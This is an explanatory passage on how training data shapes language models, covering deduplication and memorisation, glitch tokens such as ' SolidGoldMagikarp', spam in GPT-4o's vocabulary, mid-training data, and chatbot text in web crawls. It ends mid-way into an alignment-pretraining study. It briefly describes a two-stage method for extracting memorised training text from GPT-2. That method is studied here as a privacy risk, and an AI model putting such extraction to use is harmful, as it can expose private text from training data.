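For any one hash function, each sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents have the same smallest number only if they share the sequence it came from. The probability of this is their Jaccard similarity, s. All 20 numbers in a bucket agree with probability s²⁰, so the probability that at least one of the 450 buckets agrees is

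P(match) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

For a similarity of 0.7, s²⁰ is about 0.0008. The chance that none of the 450 buckets agrees is 0.9992⁴⁵⁰, or about 70%, so the chance of a match is about 30%. The table compares these settings with the smaller ones in *The FineWeb Datasets*, which uses 14 buckets of 8 numbers.

| Jaccard similarity | Match probability, 450 buckets of 20 | Match probability, 14 buckets of 8 |
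|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% |

With more and larger buckets, the probability of a match rises more sharply around the chosen similarity. Lee and colleagues also checked that each possible match had an actual Jaccard similarity and an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer document. FineWeb's developers accepted any match in a bucket as a duplicate.

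Both teams then grouped the matches into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C aren't very similar. In C4, 3.04% of documents were near-duplicates. Most clusters were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 documents.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash works especially well on licences in which only the names differ and on filler text written for search engines. Base models often produce both kinds of text without a prompt.

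### Copying before and after deduplication

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 with near-copies removed, and one on C4 with exact copies removed. Each model generated 100,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens in each condition, sampling from the 50 most likely tokens at every step. The prompts were the first 32 tokens of documents. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data, for models trained for one pass through the corpus.

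| Prompt | Original C4 | Near-copies removed | Exact copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Test document with a duplicate in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Test document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

When models generated text without a prompt, removing near-duplicates from the training data reduced copying from that data by a factor of 10, and removing exact duplicates reduced it by a factor of 14. After a second pass through the data, the factors were about 6 and 9. Removing near-duplicates made no difference when the prompt came from a training document that had no duplicates, which suggests the reductions elsewhere came from removing the duplicates themselves.

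Most of the text copied without a prompt was advertising. One passage, inviting readers to discuss their project with a company's client service staff, occurs 5,497 times in C4. In the 2026 study by Barmina and colleagues, the text copied without a prompt was also mostly boilerplate and code.

Copying rates from different studies are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues report that more than 5% of the tokens in a large set of outputs from GPT-Neo 1.3B belonged to a copied passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives a rate of 0.16% for the same model, but it counts 50-token sequences instead of single tokens. One 50-token copy in a 1,000-token text makes up 5% of the text's tokens but only about 0.1% of the text's overlapping 50-token sequences, so the difference in counting may explain most of the gap.

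Models trained on deduplicated data predicted ordinary text at least as well as models trained on the original data. When the researchers removed exact copies, perplexity on Wikipedia articles improved by almost 3 points, even though the model trained on fewer tokens. Models trained on deduplicated data did worse only on test documents that had copies in the original training data, which a model trained on those copies can predict well by reciting them. About 4.6% of C4's test documents had a near-copy in the training set, so a model's average test score can overstate how well it predicts new text.

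### How copying grows with the number of copies

The method behind much of this research comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which showed that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) describes the method in two stages. The first stage generates a large amount of text from GPT-2, including text without a prompt. The second selects outputs that GPT-2 predicted much better than expected, based on another model's perplexity, the text's compressed size, or GPT-2's own perplexity on the text in lower case.

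According to Lee and colleagues, this search found 604 samples that came from the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that people identified these samples by hand, so the number is only a loose lower limit. We can also infer little from it about passages that occur once, because Kandpal and colleagues found that the scoring methods did little better than chance on them.

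Kandpal and colleagues then measured how the number of copies of a passage in the training data affects how often a model writes it. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training passage appeared. On average, a passage with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, compared with ten times as often if a model matched its corpus exactly. Even so, the models produced repeated passages far less often than the training data contained them.

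Kandpal and colleagues leave the cause of this steep rise open. One possible reason is that, as with loops, small increases in each token's probability multiply over a whole passage. If extra copies raise each token's probability from 0.7 to 0.9, a 25-token passage becomes more than 500 times as likely. Doubling the number of training passes through the whole corpus also roughly tripled copying, regardless of how many copies a passage had.

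They also tested two of Lee and colleagues' models by generating a million samples from each. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained on C4 with exact copies removed produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Carlini and colleagues tested the same family of models with prompts from the training data and found that deduplication reduced copying only for passages with up to about 100 copies. They always chose the most likely next token and checked whether the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing exact copies reduced the share that the model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%. The models still reproduced passages with at least 408 copies more often than any others.

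Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication misses some copies. MinHash compares whole documents, so it can miss a repeated paragraph if the rest of the page differs. Exact matching can miss a template if changed names or dates break it into stretches shorter than 50 tokens. Both methods could miss the earlier example, in which three words in 100 were changed. Its similarity of 0.73 is below the 0.8 threshold, and each unchanged stretch is about 25 words long.

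Some text is easy to reproduce for reasons other than duplication. In another model family, T5, passages with 138 to 158 copies were memorised more often than passages with 159 to 196. Carlini and colleagues found that the first group consisted mostly of blank space.

### How repeated data weakens a model

Duplicates can also make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of tests, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% repeated a small sample. When the sample was 0.1% the size of the training data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly as one with 340 million.

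The damage depends on the number of copies as well as the total amount of repeated text. Ten copies of 1% of the data and 1,000 copies of 0.01% both fill 10% of the training, but Hernandez and colleagues found the most damage at a middle number of copies. They suspect that in this range a model can memorise the repeated sample, but only by using much of its capacity. A larger sample with few copies is too hard to memorise, and a tiny sample takes up little capacity.

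Duplicates can make a model better at reciting its training data but worse at using the text in its prompt. Repetition did the most harm to copying from the prompt, which the researchers tested with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as models a third their size. On ordinary text, the harm was equivalent to losing at most 15% of their parameters. Induction heads, the parts of a model that find and continue earlier patterns, also became weaker. Very small models became worse at repeating names that had already appeared in a text, such as "Dursley".

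### How removing copies can increase the share of junk

These results suggest that developers should remove as many copies as possible. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) argues for deduplicating a whole corpus at once, because deduplicating each source separately leaves any overlap between sources. FineWeb's developers also expected this to help, but in their experiments it did not help as they had expected.

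FineWeb came from 96 Common Crawl releases, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. The developers started with the newest release and worked backwards, removing any document that matched one in a newer release. This removed up to 90% of the oldest releases and left 4 trillion tokens. They then trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion of these tokens. On average across the tests, it scored barely higher than a model trained without deduplication and far lower than a model trained on RefinedWeb.

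To find out why, the developers examined one release from 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on this text and another on the text they had originally kept. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the developers read samples, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the part they had originally kept.

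Suppose a useful page stays online for years and appears in 20 crawls, while 20 different spam pages each appear in one crawl and then go offline. The useful page accounts for half of the 40 documents. Deduplicating across all crawls leaves one copy of it and all 20 spam pages, so its share falls to 1 in 21, or about 5%. That copy is in the newest crawl, so the older crawls contain only spam.

Old crawls shrink considerably when developers keep only the newest copy of a duplicated page. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) used this rule, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. It didn't compare the quality of the pages kept and removed, so it doesn't show whether the rule makes the remaining text better or worse.

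FineWeb's developers then deduplicated each release separately. This kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched the RefinedWeb model. A page could now appear in the corpus once for every release that contained it, up to 96 times. The developers suggest that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried several lighter ways of deduplicating across releases, but none improved on separate deduplication.

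These experiments measured average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, not how often the models would write spam. But if advertisements and keyword lists made up a larger share of the training data, those types would have more weight in the sum over document types, even without a prompt. Removing duplicates could therefore reduce copied boilerplate and still make new text in the style of spam more common.

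### Repeating good text on purpose

Some developers remove nearly all copies and then add repetition back for selected documents. *Olmo 3* describes three stages of deduplication for the model's web data:

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | | 38.7 billion |
| Exact copies | Documents with identical text | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash | Near-copies, keeping the newest version | 9.8 billion |
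| Suffix array | Repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy | 9.7 billion |

The last stage removed few whole documents but 14% of the text. Much of this was boilerplate such as page headers and footers.

The developers knew this would discard useful information, since earlier research had found that pages with more copies tend to be slightly better. They decided what to repeat using the quality ranking described earlier instead of the number of copies. For example, to choose 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, a simple cutoff would take the best quarter once, whereas their method takes several copies of the best 5% and one copy of other documents until it reaches the total. They set the limit of seven copies after testing, because further repetition quickly becomes less useful.

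Ranking by quality may also solve the problem FineWeb's developers found. Pages kept because nobody copied them still have to score above the lowest 40% of their topic. But this depends on the classifier, and fluent spam, such as the invented page about hiking boots, could even appear several times.

*Fine PT-PT Web* keeps one document from each cluster of copies and gives it a weight that rises with the size of the cluster. Anyone who trains on the corpus can then repeat documents according to these weights. The weight is capped for very large clusters, which usually contain spam or boilerplate. A page with 20 copies would count for more than a page with one, but the wedding passage wouldn't get 61,036 times the weight of ordinary text.

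Deliberate repetition can bring back some of the copying that deduplication removes. OLMo 3's final training mixture contained 409 billion tokens of code drawn from a separate collection of 137 billion, so each token appeared about three times on average. This may help explain why so many of OLMo 3's long unprompted copies were code. But Barmina and colleagues compared finished models, so their study can't separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of duplicates already in the code.

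## Why do some rare strings make a model write nonsense?

Some strings have their own token but hardly occur in the model's training text. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. When a prompt contains such a token, the model can respond with an unrelated word, an insult or the same text over and over.

An ordinary greeting doesn't trigger this failure, because "Hello" is common in almost any English text and its token gets plenty of training. A model also gives under-trained tokens very low probabilities, so it rarely writes one on its own. Under-trained tokens therefore don't explain the anime review or the copied licences.

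### How a string gets a token but little training

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single bytes (for English, single letters and symbols) and builds longer tokens from them. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

Suppose a tokenizer's training text contains only the word "hello" 1,000 times and the username "xqz" 3,000 times. The pairs "xq" and "qz" each occur 3,000 times, while each pair in "hello" occurs 1,000 times. If the first merge joins "x" and "q", the second joins "xq" and "z". After these two merges, the username is a single token, while "hello" still takes five.

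The algorithm counts occurrences, not documents, so one page can be enough to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to single documents. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect, came from one file of solutions to a word game.

The developers then filter the model's training data. If "xqz" posted mostly in a forum where people count upwards, a rule against pages with too few letters would discard most of those threads. The vocabulary is already fixed, so the token stays, but almost no text is left to train it.

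The model represents each input token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Training adjusts an embedding only when its token appears in the input. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. If each step shrinks an unused embedding by 0.003%, then 100,000 steps leave about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its random starting values. In both cases, it contains almost no information about the string.

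The model also computes a score for each token it might write next. At every position, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of the others. Training only lowers the score of a token that is never correct, so the model becomes almost unable to write it.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as "xq" in the example. The tokenizer always joins "xq" to the "z" that follows, so "xq" never appears as a separate token in the training text.

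### The case of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident while grouping the tokens of GPT models by the similarity of their embeddings. When they looked for the token nearest the centre of each group, the same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The leading space in the first two is part of the token.

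In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokens had played little part in training, but had no good explanation for their position. In the largest GPT-2 model, such tokens tended to be as far as possible from the average.

When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 trained on instructions to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary at temperature 0. It repeated the vast majority correctly. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problematic tokens. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. The table shows some of GPT-3's answers when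 asked to repeat a string.

| String to repeat | Part of GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers", another of the strange tokens |
| " attRot" | A loop of single letters that spell "bye" and "llow" |

Some answers changed between attempts, although a temperature of 0 should always give the same text. For " guiActiveUn", GPT-3 wrote "You are not a robot" about as often as the sentence about the banana. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores, so rounding errors determined which one GPT-3 wrote.

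These answers came from post-trained models, but the errors may have started before post-training. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a social media thread, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 often answered "distribute" or "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute", and text-davinci-002 "disperse". One contributor used such similarities to match instruction-trained models with their base models. If the matches are right, the wrong association was already in the base model and remained after post-training.

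GPT-2 seems to have learned more about some of these strings. Land and Bartolo's tests confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, although all three use the same tokenizer. *Glitch token catalog*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-2 almost always continued "cffffcc" with "00" and then code. The completed string contains the color code for yellow text in the game World of Warcraft.

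Many of the strings came from usernames, online shops and computer games. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards one post at a time. *Glitch token catalog* searched the 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. It found "catentry", from inventory software, in four files and "UCHIJ", from Minecraft crash reports, in five. The vocabulary also has tokens for long runs of "ÃÂ", a common encoding error. The post traced the longest runs to old comments on a single website.

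Most known glitch tokens were rare in OpenWebText, but rarity can't explain every case, because the token ".[" appeared in 20,604 of its files, usually before a reference number in a Wikipedia article. The post suggests that a model also learns to ignore tokens that don't help it predict what follows, but it doesn't test this by training a model.

Rumbelow and Watkins call the mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the training text only a "possible, partial explanation". OpenAI hasn't published either set of text for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so outsiders can't check which pages it removed. Comparisons between open models provide better evidence.

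### Searching models for under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo developed a method that needs the model's parameters and tokenizer but not its training data:

1. It sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from text.
2. It ranks the rest by how untrained their embeddings look. In most models, it looks for very short input embeddings. If a model uses the same table for input and output, it looks for embeddings that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.
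3. It tests the most suspicious 2% with three repetitive prompts. One shows a device that copies its input exactly, with many examples that all contain the token.
4. It confirms a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%, even though the prompts make it the obvious continuation.

The researchers checked the ranking with OLMo 1.7, whose training data is public. Tokens whose embeddings looked less trained occurred less often in the data. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191, more than 90% of which ranked in the top 2%.

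They found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The next table compares models with the same or closely related tokenizers. They tested about 1,000 candidtate tokens in each model.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the Pile | 10 |
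| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's | 14 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, the same corpus used to build their tokenizer. OLMo used that tokenizer but trained on different data, and it had more than ten times as many under-trained tokens. This fits well with the explanation that a mismatch between tokenizer data and training data leaves tokens under-trained, though the models also differ in other ways. Such differences can matter even within one model family. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B had 800.

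Another cause, besides filtering, is that some vocabularies include tokens reserved for later use or bytes that never occur in valid text. Other faults can end a document by accident. For example, StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for one byte and replaces it with the end-of-text token, so the model may start an unrelated document in the middle of the user's text.

Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a merge's count.

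### Spam phrases in OpenAI's newer vocabularies

OpenAI introduced a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, soon published a list of its 100 longest Chinese tokens. *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that only three were everyday expressions. The others were phrases used in gambling or pornography, and the longest advertised free Japanese pornographic videos. Cai blamed poor cleaning of the Chinese text used to train the tokenizer. Fanatical Futurist (2024), a technology website, adds that spammers may have inserted such phrases into unrelated pages.

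For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled the vocabulary and found 459 tokens about gambling and 219 about adult content among those with more than two Chinese characters. The first version of the paper puts these at more than 40% of the long Chinese tokens. The conference version by Zhang and colleagues gives 23% in its abstract and mentions a larger total of more than 3,500 tokens, but its results table keeps the old percentages. The share is therefore uncertain, though the counts are the same in both versions.

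The researchers asked several OpenAI models to explain or repeat 773 "polluted" tokens, which included these phrases and others from video sites and unofficial game servers.

| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

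GPT-4 Turbo has an older vocabulary without these tokens, so it reads each phrase as several shorter tokens. It repeated the phrases perfectly, which suggests that the newer models fail because of the tokens, not because the phrases are hard to copy. It scored lower on explaining them, which suggests that some of the phrases are also obscure. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models use the newer vocabulary too, but the study didn't report test results for them.

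Unlike Rumbelow and Watkins, Zhang and colleagues think the spam was still present during pretraining but absent from later training, so the models learned to associate spam phrases with each other but didn't learn what they meant. As evidence, they describe a Chinese news page from mC4, a public web corpus, that repeats one gambling phrase 67 times, but we can't tell from one page what OpenAI kept. Land and Bartolo's method could help decide between the explanations, because researchers can apply it to the GPT-OSS models, whose parameters are public.

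### What a vocabulary can show about the data

A long token shows that its string was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, but not how many pages contained the string or whether those pages were also in the model's training data. When developers reuse another company's tokenizer, as many do, the vocabulary is even weaker evidence about their own data. The vocabulary is also a poor guide to what a model will write, since the newer OpenAI models often can't even repeat the spam phrases in theirs.

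The absence of spam tokens can be equally misleading. Zhang and colleagues found none in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that its data may have been clean. But Llama 3's vocabulary extends GPT-4's, and their figures imply that Llama 3's has only about 100 long Chinese tokens. GPT-4's can't have many more, so few of its tokens could be Chinese spam phrases, whether or not its data was clean.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common a string was. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent pairs first, so tokens with lower numbers are generally more common. They fitted the relationship on public corpora with the formula

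F(i) = exp(a) × iᵇ

Here F is the estimated frequency, i is the token's number, and a and b come from the fit. Since frequency falls as the number rises, b is negative. In a test on the Chinese text in mC4, the estimated share of polluted text was 3.13%, compared with a measured 2.14%. The method was less accurate for individual categories of spam.

They then applied it to token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they added such pages to the Pile at that rate and built a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its original number. But the Pile is mostly English, so this test doesn't directly confirm the estimate for Chinese data. The test also concerns the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's.

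The paper also claims that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a formal Chinese greeting, but this doesn't follow from the token numbers. The greeting is token 188,633, only 1.4% away from the name's number, so the formula should give them similar frequencies. The factor of 2.6 probably comes mostly from a later step that weights each token by its length, because the name has five characters and the greeting has two. The name may therefore take up more of the text without occurring much more often.

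## Why do some recent base models answer a greeting like an assistant?

Some recent base models answer greetings and questions because their training data contained many examples of answers. "Base" usually means that a model hasn't gone through post-training, not that it learned only from ordinary web pages. Near the end of pretraining, developers add question-answer pairs, instructions and text written by other models. Web crawls made since late 2022 also contain more and more chatbot output.

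A model trained on such data still only continues text. As in the invented corpus used earlier, adding conversations to the training data raises the probability of a conversation after "Hello", so a reply can become the most likely continuation.

### What happens in mid-training

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes mid-training as further training on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture, with a falling learning rate, to improve skills such as mathematics and reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI used such a mixture for OLMo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the mixture significantly improved many test scores.

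*Olmo 3* documents the process in more detail. The base model first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Mid-training therefore supplied less than 2% of the total. The developers chose its contents in four steps:

1. They mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a model briefly on the mixture, and compared it with one that received 10 billion tokens of web text.
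2. They combined the most useful datasets into a full mixture of 100 billion tokens. They went through five major rounds of this, and also gave the resulting models instruction tuning to check that the gains lasted.
3. They removed documents that contained questions from their own tests.
4. They trained the model on the final mixture. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they did this twice with different random seeds and merged the results.

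The table groups the datasets in the final mixture by type.

| Type of text | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 billion | 27% | 10% |
| Code | 20.0 billion | 20% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 19.2 billion | 19% | 15% |
| Questions with answers | 13.9 billion | 14% | 54% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.3 billion | 8% | 1% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 billion | 6% | 7% |
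| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 billion | 5% | 1% |

About 57% of the tokens come from datasets that the developers label as synthetic, meaning a program or another language model wrote or rewrote the text.

Questions with answers make up 14% of the tokens but more than half of the documents, because they average about 110 tokens each, compared with about 1,150 for a web page. When a model receives no prompt, its opening depends on the share of documents that begin a certain way, not on their length.

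Most of these short documents come from one dataset. The developers made it by having GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite Reddit posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. The mixture includes 101 million of these rewritten documents, 43% of its total. The model therefore learned to continue quizzes from material that could have shown it how forum threads continue.

The mixture also included 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, a collection of conversations made for post-training. The developers separated the messages with blank lines instead of the special markers of a chat template. When they tried the markers, the models kept writing them in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.4 to 0. Much of this drop occurred because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A template made of ordinary words scored 46.0, so the developers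 attribute the problem to the markers being new tokens that the models had never seen earlier in pretraining.

Developers accept these changes to the base model because they improve test results. In a comparison that held the total number of tokens constant, adding instructions and reasoning raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7, and scores rose in every group of tests.

### Why late data can count for more than its share

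The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Imagine a model with one parameter, w, which estimates the average of the values it receives. At each step it moves a fraction η of the way towards the new value x:

w ← w + η(x − w)

Each step keeps a fraction 1 − η of the previous w, so later values gradually replace earlier ones. Suppose η is 1% for 9,800 steps and then falls steadily to 0 over another 200. The last 200 values are 2% of the data but contribute nearly two-thirds of the final w.

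If η stayed at 1%, the last 200 values would determine 87% of w, so the falling rate reduces their influence. But it also lets w settle instead of jumping with every new value, and no later steps at a high rate undo the changes already made to w.

A real model has billions of parameters, and different texts affect different parameters, so mid-training doesn't erase earlier learning to this extent. Still, *Olmo 3* cites research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so the developers concentrated on removing test questions from the data used in the later stages.

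### What a model's most likely text can show

An easy way to look for such data is to give a model only its start-of-document token and use greedy decoding. In informal samples from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 8B generated a multiple-choice arithmetic question and the correct answer. OLMo 1.7, whose developers had added instruction data late in training, generated a programming question about reading a variable from another file. Microsoft's Phi-3, which was trained on a large amount of synthetic text, produced a programming question followed by an assistant's answer.

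In similar samples from 2023, four OpenAI models, two for general text and two for code, began with almost the same Java file for a "demo-service". The models may have shared a base model or some training data.

Other samples don't fit the pattern. The base version of Mistral 7B wrote a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which doesn't show whether its training included instructions. JetMoE's developers had disclosed using instruction data late in training, but their model wrote C code. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on instructions, wrote a guide to building a birdhouse. Google's Gemma only repeated its start-of-document token, possibly because the copy of the model was faulty.

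One text per model is also weak evidence of what else the model could write. Suppose 2% of documents are quizzes that all open with the token "Question", and the other 98% are split equally among 1,000 other first tokens. Each of those tokens has a probability of 0.098%, so greedy decoding always chooses "Question". The table shows how often a model that fits these documents perfectly would start a quiz.

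| Decoding method | Outputs that start a quiz |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 7% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |

Documents with a fixed opening therefore appear far more often at low temperatures than in the corpus. Greedy decoding may not find the most likely complete text, because it chooses one token at a time. Many samples at a temperature of 1 would be more representative. Mid-training may also help explain the coding exercises that Barmina and colleagues found in OLMo 3's unprompted output, but their study didn't test this.

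### Chatbot text in web crawls

A developer who adds no synthetic text may still collect it from the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They used two programs that detect AI-generated text and corrected the results for false alarms and missed cases. The share of pages containing text written or edited by a language model rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

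The share was highest, at 27.5%, on the websites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. On the most prominent sites it was 11.6%. The correction depends on estimates of how often the detectors fail, which could be wrong for the newest models. The figures also describe pages before filtering. Chatbot text is usually fluent, so it probably passes most hand-written filtering rules, and a quality classifier trained on chatbot answers may even score it above other text.

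Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 account of how the company built that corpus, describes a simpler check based on the combined frequency of words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". This frequency stayed about the same in crawls up to early 2023 and then rose steeply. People use some of these words too, so the frequency shows a trend but doesn't measure how much of the text came from chatbots.

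Most AI-generated web pages probably aren't conversations. An AI-written article about roof repairs may change a base model's style without teaching it to reply to a greeting. Pages that reproduce a question and a chatbot's answer are more likely to teach it to reply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek didn't deliberately add any synthetic text.

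### Answering questions and speaking as an AI

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how recent base models reply to "hello". The closest measurement is in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave several base models 500 mathematics problems without a chat template. GPT-4o mini judged whether each model tried to answer the problem or just continued the text.

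The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a "nearly pure" base model. It answered more often when the prompt presented the problem as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes the Qwen2.5 base models as good at following instructions.

The accuracy results suggest that the Qwen models had learned a particular format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five mathematics tests when given only the problem, and 23.8% when given four worked examples first. It scored 0.0% with the conversation format that helped DeepSeek's model. Alibaba used question-and-answer pairs from chat models when pretraining Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer, which would make a bare question the prompt most like the training text.

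A base model's answer to a mathematics problem is alone only weak evidence that it was trained on chatbot text, since textbooks also give solutions after problems. A low answering rate doesn't prove that a corpus is free of chatbot text. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, but its developers found OpenAI's output in its data.

Answering like an assistant is also different from claiming to be one. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted how often typical chatbot phrases occur in several collections of training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, a web-based corpus close to the one used for OLMo 2, and 2,664 times per billion in OLMo 2's instruction-tuning conversations.

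Šekrst then gave a small OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, several kinds of prompt about consciousness and other aspects of inner life. At the end of the base model's training, only 1.8% of its continuations were written in the first person as an AI. After instruction tuning, 31.1% were. Across the base model's training, 74% of the continuations written as an AI followed a prompt that began a story about a chatbot, so the base model mostly wrote as an AI when it was continuing a story about one. When Šekrst removed the chat template from the post-trained versions, the share of continuations written as an AI fell from 31–34% to 5–7%.

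Experiments on larger models suggest the same thing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of post-trained models that corresponds to the assistant character. It then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, in that direction while they completed descriptions of themselves. The completions tended to describe helpful kinds of people, which suggests that the idea of being an AI comes mainly from post-training.

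These results don't rule out a recent base model calling itself ChatGPT. Chatbot text has become much more common since Dolma v1.7, and one copied answer could be enough to make a model occasionally claim this. But no study seems to have measured how often base models do so.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

A base model's training text also affects what kind of assistant it imitates. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They changed only the material about AI systems, adding artificial news reports, research papers, stories and other documents for two of the models. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

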